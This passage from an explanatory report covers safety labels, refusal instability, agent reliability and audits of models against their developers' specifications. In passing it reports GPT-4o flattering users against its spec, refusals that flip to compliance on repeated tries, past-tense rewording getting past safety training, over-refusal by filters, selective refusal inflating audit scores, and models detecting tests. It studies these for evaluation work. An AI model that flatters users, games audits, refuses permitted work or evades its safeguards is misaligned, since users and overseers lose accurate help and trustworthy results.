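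Participants checked more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. This suspicion helped them reject wrong answers, but it also made them reject right ones. The chatbot's style may also have affected their judgment. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot used emojis and called every question amazing than when it was neutral. This evidence is tentative because the comparison was one of many and the effect was not clear across all the answers.

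People who checked with another AI system were more accurate, but people who checked ordinary websites weren't. The researchers deliberately chose questions with confusing or conflicting sources, so web searches probably work better for most everyday questions. The search button and browser tracking may also have made people check more than they normally would.

### What a label should be worth

People who can't judge a system themselves may look for a safety label. Whether the label should change their minds depends on how often it appears on safe systems and how often it appears on unsafe ones. Suppose there are 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones. The table compares three possible labels.

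| Label | Safe systems that carry it | Unsafe systems that carry it | Chance that a labelled system is safe | Chance that an unlabelled system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to get | 90 | 80 | 53% | 33% |
| Strict audit | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| Sought more by unsafe makers | 40 | 60 | 40% | 60% |

Of the 170 systems with the easy label, 90 are safe, so a labelled system has a 53 per cent chance of being safe. Without a label to go on, the chance would be 50 per cent, so the label is almost useless, even though nearly every safe system has it. Of the 100 systems that pass the strict audit, 90 are safe. Of the 100 with the last label, 40 are safe, so a rational buyer should trust a system with that label less than one without it.

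The same calculation works for any trust signal if we use odds, meaning the chance that a system is safe divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after seeing the signal = odds before × (share of safe systems with the signal ÷ share of unsafe systems with it)

The fraction in brackets is about 1.1 for the easy label, 9 for the strict audit and 0.67 for the label that unsafe makers seek more. If the fraction equals 1, the signal shouldn't change anyone's mind. The starting odds matter too. If only one system in ten is safe, even passing the strict audit raises a system's chance of being safe to only 50 per cent.

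This helps explain why appearances are poor evidence about chatbots. Gulati and Oliver describe an authority bias, in which users assume that a system is correct because it seems knowledgeable. A confident, well-organised answer from a human writer may be some evidence of expertise, but a chatbot can write just as well when it is wrong, which brings the fraction close to 1. Magnus similarly argues that chatbots pose a new problem for the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources. If wrong answers come with links as often as right ones, an unopened link is no reason to trust an answer.

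A shopper who sees a badge on an app usually can't tell what fraction of badged apps are safe. So although labels often raise trust in experiments, this doesn't show that people are responding sensibly. A certifier could help by publishing its failure rate and the results of later checks on the systems it approved.

### When untrustworthy firms seek the label

Privacy seals, which websites displayed to reassure visitors, are a real example of the last row of the table. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of these seals, with other sites. He used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software.

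A little over 5 per cent of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with about 2.5 per cent of the uncertified ones. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, which suggests that it didn't arise just because certified sites were larger businesses with more opportunities to misbehave.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which a scheme disproportionately attracts the applicants it should keep out. A seal helps a dubious shop much more than an honest one that already has a good reputation, and the dubious shop can get the seal if the issuer checks applicants only lightly. The Better Business Bureau's privacy seal had tougher requirements and didn't show the same pattern.

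About 95 per cent of the TRUSTe sites were trustworthy, so a visitor who trusted the seal would usually have come to no harm. But the seal was a reason for more caution, because sites that had it were roughly twice as likely to be untrustworthy. It also covered only privacy practices, not everything SiteAdvisor tested, so a site could follow its privacy policy and still offer harmful downloads. Many visitors probably didn't make that distinction.

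AI labels could have the same problem, though people have other information about the handful of well-known companies that make the most widely used chatbots. Adverse selection seems more likely among the many small companies that build apps on those companies' models, since their customers may have little information besides a badge.

A weak AI safety label could attract the worst makers for years before anyone noticed, because their products are hard for outsiders to test. An outsider can test a website for spam by signing up with a new email address and counting the messages. There is no equally simple way to test whether a health chatbot gives safe advice to thousands of different people. A law requiring every maker to undergo the same audit would remove the problem of who chooses to apply, but the label would still be almost useless if the audit were easy to pass.

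### Do visible safeguards make people careless?

People may check a system less when they see that it has safeguards, much as a driver might pay less attention in a car with automatic braking. The direct evidence of this for AI is thin and mixed.

The clearest sign is the slightly lower vigilance that people reported towards the certified system in the bacteria experiment, but that measured only what they said about themselves. The experiments on search answers also recorded how long people spent on each question, and the results don't point to a general loss of care:

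- Links made people spend about six seconds longer on each question. The extra time came mostly in the first three questions, so the habit may not last.
- Highlighting made people spend less time, but it also lowered their trust, so they weren't relaxing because they felt safe.
- Google's own explanation of its AI search, which described measures to reduce invented facts as well as the system's remaining limitations, had no clear effect on average trust or on the time people spent. It did raise trust among people who had never used generative AI.

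The last result resembles the earlier finding that a passage praising AI companies' safeguards didn't significantly raise trust. If people barely react to a description of safeguards, reading one probably doesn't make them much more careless either. New users may be an exception, because they have less experience of their own to rely on.

Yazan and colleagues found that many people accepted wrong answers even though they could easily have checked them. Every participant had a search button, so the study doesn't show whether having one made people careless. A better experiment would give everyone the same system, tell only half of them about its safeguards, and plant faults that the safeguards don't cover. Researchers could then count how many faults each group caught.

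Users can check less and still be safer if a safeguard removes enough errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers and users catch half of them, so 50 get through. If a new filter removes 60 of the wrong answers, at most 40 can get through, even if users stop checking altogether. But if the filter removes only 20, and users who know about it catch just a quarter of the remaining 80, then 60 get through, which is more than before. Checking less is therefore most dangerous when a safeguard is easy to see but doesn't work very well.

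## Do guardrails make a model's behaviour more predictable?

Guardrails may make a model's behaviour more predictable, but the evidence doesn't isolate their effect. Chat models' behaviour varies less than that of the raw models developers build them from, but developers add much more than safety in the process. Small models with safety training still refuse some harmful requests on one attempt and answer them on the next. The newest AI agents repeat their successes much more dependably than older agents do, though no evidence links that improvement to guardrails.

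A person who checks a system less because it has a safeguard is betting that they can foresee what it will do. Predictability can mean at least four things here:

- The system gives the same answer when someone repeats a request.
- It gives the same answer when someone rewords the request.
- Its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- People can foresee what it will do, including where it will fail.

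A system can have one of these without the others. A health chatbot that states the same wrong dose every time is repeatable, but a parent who relies on it doesn't expect the mistake.

Predictability also depends on the conditions in which a system operates. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence. They add that the evidence may no longer be valid after a developer changes the model, the prompt, a policy or a tool. For example, earlier test results may not apply once a company updates its filter.

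### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a reply to a risky request has an 80 per cent chance of starting with "I", as in "I can't help with that", and a 20 per cent chance of starting with "Sure". If someone sends the request ten times, about two replies will start with "Sure". Each later token depends on the ones before it, so those replies will probably go on to answer the request.

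A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to 1, which turns 80 and 20 per cent into about 94 and 6. At 0, it always takes the most likely token, so every reply should start with "I". Even then, the output can vary slightly, because computers round numbers differently depending on how they split up the calculation, and a tiny difference can change which token has the highest probability.

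### How often do refusals change?

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models. Each model replied to every request 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sorted the 70,080 replies into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, the decision changed at least once across the 20 replies for 18 to 28 per cent of the requests.

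A request counts towards that figure even if 19 replies were refusals and one was a partial answer. Larsen therefore also calculated a Safety Stability Index for each request:

index = largest number of replies with the same decision ÷ total number of replies

If a model refuses a request 12 times, partly answers it 5 times and complies 3 times, the index is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8.

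| Model | Requests with a changed decision | Unstable requests | Replies that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |

Gemma was the most consistent model and refused least often, while Qwen 3 refused most often and changed its decision on the most requests. The index measures agreement, not safety, so a model that complied with a harmful request all 20 times would score a perfect 1.

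The share of requests with a changed decision also depends on how many times the tester asks. If a model refuses a request 95 per cent of the time, the chance of getting at least one different decision is 23 per cent in five attempts and 64 per cent in 20. With five attempts at each temperature, Larsen found that the decision changed for an average of 8 per cent of requests at temperature 0 and 19 per cent at temperature 1. A developer can therefore make refusals more repeatable by lowering the temperature, without changing the guardrail.

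Several things make the 18 to 28 per cent look worse than it is:

- Many of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average across the four models fell from 25 to 11 per cent.
- The judging model made mistakes. A second judge also sorted the replies of two of the models, and when Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, changed decisions fell from 27 to 17.5 per cent of requests. Some of that drop may come from discarding replies that really were borderline.
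- Copyright requests, such as asking for a passage from a book, were far less stable than the rest. About 100 of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, and neither judge found more than about 125 unstable requests of all kinds for any model. Requests about self-harm, by contrast, had an average index of 0.99, although there were only 15 of them.

The copyright result suggests that models behave most consistently where the line between allowed and forbidden is clearest. Larsen's explanation is that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing a copyrighted text counts as harm. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it by varying the training. All four models were also small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results may not hold for the much larger models behind the best-known chatbots.

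This instability matters to anyone who reads safety test results, because many testers ask each question only once. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the most common of the 20 decisions 92.5 per cent of the time, so a tester who asked once would misjudge about one request in 13. With ten replies, agreement rose to 97.8 per cent. Both figures are slightly too high, because the replies being checked are among the 20 used to determine the most common decision. Larsen used plain requests, and guardrails are generally less dependable against people who try to get round them.

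### Measuring whether an agent is reliable

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a booking database. An unpredictable agent can take a harmful action, such as refunding the wrong customer, as well as give a bad answer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web, and from τ-bench they used 26 airline customer-service tasks.

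Rabanser and colleagues defined twelve metrics in four groups: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether its confidence is a good guide to its success, and how much harm its failures do. They ran every task five times. For outcome consistency, they took the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task, *p*, and calculated:

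outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

A success rate of 0.5 gives (1 − 1)² = 0, the lowest possible score. A rate of 0.8 gives 0.6² = 0.36, and 0.95 gives 0.9² = 0.81. A rate of 0.05 also gives 0.81, because an agent that nearly always fails is as consistent as one that nearly always succeeds.

An agent's score is the average over its tasks, so two equally accurate agents can have very different scores. Suppose both succeed 60 per cent of the time. If the first always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, it scores 1. If the second has a 60 per cent chance on every task, its score is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. People can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does.

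Five runs are few for this purpose. They can't split evenly, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance on every task would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0. An earlier version of the formula had a bigger flaw. It gave a score of 0 to every task on which the five runs didn't all have the same result, as Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains.

Rabanser and colleagues tested how well agents cope with reworded tasks. They had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the way real users type, with typos and abbreviations, then divided the success rate on the reworded tasks by the rate on the originals. An agent that completes 80 per cent of the original tasks and 68 per cent of the reworded ones scores 0.85. Agents generally coped better with simulated technical faults, such as a tool that timed out, than with rewording. Because the score compares only averages, an agent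 that started failing ten tasks after rewording and started completing ten others would score a perfect 1, although its behaviour had changed on 20 tasks.

The agents also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, which allows two tests. The first is whether their average confidence matches their success rate. The second, called discrimination, is whether they report higher confidence when they have succeeded than when they have failed. If an agent completes 80 out of 100 tasks and reports 80 per cent confidence every time, its average confidence is right, but users can't tell from its ratings which 20 tasks to check.

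The tracker's overall scores show which parts of reliability go with accuracy. The table compares the least and most accurate of the 15 agents.

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Success after rewording, relative to the original wording | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Confidence right on average | 0.36 | 0.80 |
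| Higher confidence for successes than for failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. This conclusion depends partly on the scale, because the least accurate agent already scored 0.69 for reliability, which left less room for improvement. From the least accurate agent to the most accurate, the gap to a perfect score shrinks by about three-quarters for accuracy and about half for reliability.

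The individual measures are more informative than the overall score. These two agents differ in reliability mostly because one agent's average confidence was closer to its actual success rate. The most accurate agent's confidence was still hardly better than chance at separating its successes from its failures. A user could trust its estimate of its overall success rate, but would get almost no warning about a particular mistake.

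Agents' confidence can also be too high or too low. On τ-bench, all the agents were overconfident. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), agents succeeded in 93 per cent of runs on the CORE-Bench benchmark but reported an average confidence of only 32 per cent. Someone who relied on that figure would waste a lot of time rechecking correct work.

### Do newer agents repeat their successes?

The tracker now includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. But on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Later tests of stronger models are more encouraging.

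*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports how agents did on 507 business tasks, each repeated 20 times. GPT-5.2 succeeded 46 per cent of the time on average, but on all 20 attempts for only 12 per cent of the tasks. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 58 and 47 per cent. If GPT-6 Astra had had a 58 per cent chance on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row, so it must have been highly dependable on some tasks and poor on others. Greater capability doesn't guarantee consistency. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94 per cent of the tasks, but on all 20 attempts for only 18 per cent.

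Other tests suggest that the best models have become more consistent. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), agents carried out long chains of dependent software requests. Requiring success on all five attempts, instead of averaging them, lowered the leading models' scores by only 2 to 4 percentage points, but lowered the score of GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, by 26 points. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models repeated their successes more often on every benchmark except HealthBench, which covers health questions. A health chatbot may therefore not benefit from the general trend.

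Models' results still vary a lot on hard tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of difficult programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five attempts for only 9. GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on 36 tasks and on all five attempts for 15. A programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best one would do better with Opus 5.5, while someone who needs the first attempt to be right would do better with GPT-6 Astra.

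Measurements of how much an agent's results vary can change from one round of testing to the next. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent built on a Claude Sonnet model got varying results on 25 per cent of 87 tasks in one round. In another round, with the same settings and 50 of the same tasks, it got varying results on 46 per cent. Small differences between agents on a single benchmark therefore deserve little weight.

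Some agents also fail consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents doing data analysis knew when to continue, stop or change course. When the right decision was to change course, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task entirely right on all three attempts, and results remained poor when the agents tried again. A business could foresee this failure and keep a person in charge of such decisions.

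### Mistakes that follow no pattern

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and several universities, examined whether models make the same mistakes each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A chatbot that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 16. A chatbot that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half averages 10, so it has no bias, but its variance is 16. Both have the same mean squared error, but only the first makes the same mistake every time, so a tester could predict it.

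Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first chatbot and 1 for the second. They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, adapting the formula to each kind of task. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

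The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer than usual reasoning were more incoherent, though about as accurate. But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So length itself is probably not the cause, and unusually long reasoning may instead be a sign that the model is struggling.

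Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall than smaller ones. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

A better model can have higher incoherence while making fewer erratic mistakes, because incoherence is the share of its total error that is due to variance. If total error falls from 40 to 10 and the part due to variance falls from 10 to 5, incoherence doubles from 25 to 50 per cent, even though variance has halved.

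The choice of safeguard depends on whether a model's errors come from variance or bias. Averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance in proportion to their number, so averaging four answers leaves a quarter of it. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini. Averaging does not reduce bias, and it rarely helps once an agent has taken an action such as sending a payment. To correct a bias, developers have to change the model or add a rule for that particular mistake.

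Hägele and colleagues also infer that failures of very capable AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for that is less direct. They acknowledge that the objectives in their tasks matched what the developers wanted, and they expect bias to matter more where training rewards the wrong thing.

### Can people foresee a model's mistakes?

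People's forecasts of a model's behaviour matter most for trust, because users decide when to rely on it. The best-known study, now dated, is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting a list. They also asked people how hard the questions were.

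People's sense of difficulty was a useful guide, because models made more mistakes on questions people found harder. But the models also failed on some very easy questions. A user who had seen a model add 50-digit numbers would reasonably expect it to manage "Add 3913 and 92", but it might get the answer wrong. For most kinds of question, people could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty.

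In a second study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' answers were right, and people often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they recognised as hard. The exceptions were easy additions and many of the anagrams, since anyone can quickly check whether an anagram's letters match.

The researchers later found similar problems in OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (2024), a press release. Those models are also old now, and current ones are far more capable, so the study's error rates are weak evidence about today's chatbots. The broader finding may hold up better. In the agent tests by Rabanser and colleagues, accuracy still fell as tasks got harder, so difficulty remains a rough guide to where agents fail. But those tests measured how well agents judged their own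 success, which is no substitute for asking users what they expect.

A direct test would be to show people some of a chatbot's replies and ask them to predict how it will respond to new requests. If their predictions were more accurate for a version with guardrails than for one without, the guardrails would have made the chatbot more predictable to users.

### The same model with and without guardrails

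To find out whether guardrails make a model more predictable, researchers need to compare the model with and without them, keeping everything else the same. They would give both versions the same harmful, harmless and borderline requests many times, in several wordings. Comparing two companies' chatbots isn't enough, because the chatbots also differ in size, training data and sampling temperature.

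Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, came fairly close. They compared raw Llama models with chat versions of the same models, which had gone through alignment tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. They measured the "branching factor", which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. If a model is equally likely to choose any of 12 tokens, its branching factor is 12. More generally:

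branching factor = e^(average entropy per token)

Entropy measures how uncertain the choice of the next token is, and the branching factor expresses that uncertainty as an effective number of plausible tokens. Alignment tuning reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. These reductions compound with each token. With a branching factor of 3, there are about 59,000 plausible ways to write the next ten tokens, compared with about 58 when the branching factor is 1.5.

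This is good evidence that alignment tuning makes a model's wording more predictable. It is weaker evidence about guardrails, because the tuning also teaches models to answer questions in a helpful tone and a standard format. Yang and colleagues narrowed a raw model's choices without adding any safeguard, by starting its reply with words typical of a chat model, such as "Sure".

Predictable wording can also hide unpredictable decisions. In the earlier example, a reply starts with "I" 80 per cent of the time and "Sure" 20 per cent of the time, so the branching factor of the first token is only about 1.65. The rest of the reply might be almost certain after that, but one reply in five would still comply with a risky request.

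Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison with nine pairs of raw and "shaped-up" models, using 15 wordings of each kind of question. The shaped-up models generally gave steadier results across wordings and were right more often. But they avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers, because they often answered where the raw models had produced something that wasn't an answer. Three of the pairs, all from the Llama 2 family, involved safety training. The shaped-up models in the other six had learned to follow instructions without it, so safety training can't explain the pattern as a whole.

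A guardrail can make a model safer but less repeatable. Suppose a raw model complies with a harmful request on all 20 attempts, which gives it a stability index of 1. After safety training, it refuses 12 times, partly answers 5 times and complies 3 times. The index falls to 0.6, even though the model fully complies far less often. With better training, the model might refuse all 20 times, and the index would return to 1. Because a partly successful guardrail can make a model look unpredictable, researchers should report how often the model complies as well as how often it changes its decision.

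The effect on the accuracy of models' confidence isn't settled either. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on human feedback made it less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that training after the initial stage is now reducing overconfidence, but they compared different models rather than the same model before and after it. The effect may depend on whether developers reward honest estimates or answers that sound sure.

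### How filters go wrong

A filter can mistakenly let a harmful request or reply through, or block a harmless one, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process on a computer. Models also refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. The study of refusal stability can't measure over-refusal because all 876 requests were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

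A low rate of wrongful blocking can still affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If its filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones, it blocks 950 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones.

| Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful | 950 | 50 |
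| 999,000 harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 |

About 84 per cent of the blocked requests are harmless, so a user who is blocked would usually be right to think the filter had made a mistake, even though it is right about more than 99 per cent of all requests. Making the filter less strict would cause it to miss more harmful requests. A figure for how many harmful requests a filter catches therefore means little without one for how many harmless requests it blocks, measured on the kinds of request that real users send.

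A filter that applies fixed rules to the request makes the same decision every time, but one that checks the reply can make different decisions about the same request, because the model writes a different reply each time. Checking replies can still make harmful answers much rarer. If a model gives a harmful answer in 3 out of 20 attempts and the filter catches nine-tenths of those answers, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer through falls from 15 to 1.5 per cent.

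Many filters are AI models, and these can disagree about what counts as harmful. The judging models in Larsen's study did much the same job as a filter that reads replies. Of the replies that both judges read, Claude 3.5 Haiku classified 2,915 as full compliance, and Llama 3.1 70B classified 940 of those as refusals. A company that used one of these models as its filter would therefore have blocked quite different replies from a company that used the other. Neither judge was necessarily right, so the 940 disagreements don't give an error rate for either model.

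A filter of this kind may classify the same reply differently each time it runs. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests. For 9 of them, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, put the identical replies in different categories. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed. A company can set its filter's temperature to 0, but small differences in wording can still lead the filter to treat two similar replies differently.

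## Do models behave as their developers' rules and test results say?

In audits, AI models follow their developers' published rules most of the time, but the scores depend heavily on which questions the auditors ask and how they mark the answers. The scores don't measure how often a model breaks its rules in ordinary use. Safety tests are also an uncertain guide to behaviour after release, partly because recent models often detect signs that they are being tested.

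A model can give the same answer every time and still not do what its developer intended. Outsiders can check for this only if they know what the developer intended.

### Rules that developers publish for their models

A behaviour specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. The best known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, describes the Model Spec as a collection of principles and rules, each with a specific authority, and the constitution as more an account of what makes Claude what it is.

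Narrow rules are easier to check than character traits. If a business tells its chatbot to reply with one haiku and the chatbot writes three, anyone can see the mistake. It takes judgement to decide whether a reply was "rationally optimistic", a trait prescribed in the Model Spec.

A model can break its developer's specification. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users more, which OpenAI's specification prohibited. OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted different kinds of feedback in training.

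### How SpecEval audited 16 models

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) carried out what they describe as the first systematic audit of models against their developers' specifications. They began by splitting the specifications into separate statements: 46 from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google.

GPT-4.1 invented situations to test each statement. For "be rationally optimistic", one situation was a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. GPT-4.1 turned the situations into prompts over several rounds, and the researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in all. Sixteen models from six companies then answered them. Three of the models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) also judged whether each answer followed the statement. In the exam example, GPT-4.1 violated the statement by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet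 offered balanced encouragement.

For the main result, each developer's model judged whether its own answers followed the developer's rules. Ahmed and colleagues regard this as a minimum standard, since a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules when it is also the judge. The compliance rate was 82% for Anthropic's model, 76% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's.

The scores were much the same when the researchers averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies, which suggests that the results don't depend on models marking their own answers generously. Google's low score was based on 23 rules from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, so the audit doesn't show that Gemini broke rules that Google had written for Gemini.

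### Why these scores are not failure rates

Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers, and real users mostly ask easier things, so OpenAI's 0.76 doesn't mean that ChatGPT breaks a rule in about one answer out of four. If one real request in 100 resembled the test prompts, and a model broke a rule on 24 per cent of those and never on the rest, it would break a rule in about one answer out of 400.

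Some of the violations were good answers. The Model Spec told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to do it by admitting their lack of expertise, suggesting precautions and giving only generic advice. In one test, the models explained how to perform CPR, which could save someone's life. The judges marked this as a violation because the instructions were too specific. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule and the judges' narrow reading of it. A model that withheld the instructions would have scored better, so anyone choosing a model by this score would have picked one that was less helpful in an emergency.

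Checking whether an AI judge repeats its verdict can miss errors in its reasoning. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four AI judges repeatedly assess the output of two imaginary human-resources programs. The judges gave the same verdict more than 99 per cent of the time, but their reasons often changed. When an instruction involved counting words, the most common reason appeared in as few as 19 per cent of the runs, because a judge might count 155 words once and a different number the next time. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for such checks and AI judges only when the meaning of a text matters.

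### Newer audits

The models in SpecEval are now old, and OpenAI has since published its own compliance figures for some later ones. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 short conversations that cover 225 parts of the Model Spec. Researchers reviewed every prompt and wrote or checked a short note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking then scored each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7.

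| Model | Answers that complied with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-5 and its successors clearly complied more than GPT-4o. Some of the gain arose because OpenAI changed the Model Spec after it had trained the older models. Compliance stopped rising after GPT-5 Thinking. The two-point drop to GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be chance with 596 prompts, and GPT-5 Thinking was also grading its own answers.

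Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts aren't weighted by how important or common the requests are. Their prompts were mostly simple, everyday requests, whereas Ahmed and colleagues looked for difficult ones, so the two sets of figures can't show whether OpenAI's models improved between the audits.

GPT-4o did much worse in an outside audit. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested eight models against obligations taken from 11 documents, including the Model Spec and Claude's constitution. They tested each obligation with four prompts: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and one that put the model under pressure to break the rule. GPT-4o failed 70.7 per cent of the Model Spec's hard constraints that applied to it. One Claude model failed none of its hard constraints, and another failed 9.1 per cent.

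OpenAI's figure and the outside figure could both be right, even though GPT-4o looks mostly compliant on the first and mostly non-compliant on the second. The 70.7 per cent is the share of rules the model failed, not the share of answers that broke a rule, and it includes prompts designed to make the model fail. If a rule counts as failed whenever the model breaks it on any of the four prompts, a model with a 26 per cent chance of breaking a given rule on each prompt will fail about 70 per cent of the rules.

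The judge was Claude Opus 4.5, which might favour its own developer's models. Rhodes and Singer checked this by having judges from two other companies mark the stored answers again. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but one model's overall compliance score changed by up to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. A company could therefore report quite different compliance scores for the same answers, depending on the judge it picked.

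Refusals complicate these audits too. Rhodes and Singer leave out prompts that a model declines to answer, which they note lets a model raise its score by refusing selectively. They also had to drop 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for forbidden content. Models probably follow those rules more reliably than most, so leaving them out makes compliance look lower than it is.

*Constitutional Adherence*, a set of outside notes on one of Anthropic's safety documents, reports that the company rates its own models from −3 to +3 and gave Claude Mythos Preview +1.36 for honesty. Readers can use these scores to compare models, but not to work out how often a model is dishonest.

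Some rules may have no published test. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming agent. The report discusses how the agent avoids destroying data, but doesn't clearly test whether it stays within the scope the user agreed to, for instance by pausing to ask for approval. Someone who gives an agent access to company files would want to know both.

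### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Safety benchmarks test models for harmful or undesirable behaviour. Ren and colleagues argued in 2024 that scores on many of these benchmarks mostly track general capability. If models that are better at mathematics and coding also get better safety scores, a developer can report progress on safety without having worked on it.

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 medical questions and counts every false answer as unsafe. A small model gets 60 right and a large one gets 85, only because it has more medical knowledge. The benchmark would show a 25-point gain in safety even though nobody added a safeguard.

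The gain is real, because patients would still be better off with the large model. A score's correlation with capability is a problem only if people take the score as evidence of something else, such as honesty or restraint. As with predictability, the fairest test of a safeguard is to compare the same model with and without it.

The overall rise in OpenAI's compliance figures, from 72 to 89 per cent, partly reflects greater capability. GPT-5 Thinking beat GPT-4o by at least 10 points in almost every part of the Model Spec, but the gap was nearly 30 points in the part called "do the best work". A more capable model would do better there even if OpenAI had trained it no more carefully to respect limits.

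Other aspects of safety seem to get worse as models become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A benchmark on which every new model improves would not show this decline.

Even a benchmark that measures the right thing can fail to separate good models from bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, so some of the harm appeared only after release. It also describes harmful requests that got past models' safety training when researchers reworded them in the past tense.

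### When a model suspects a test

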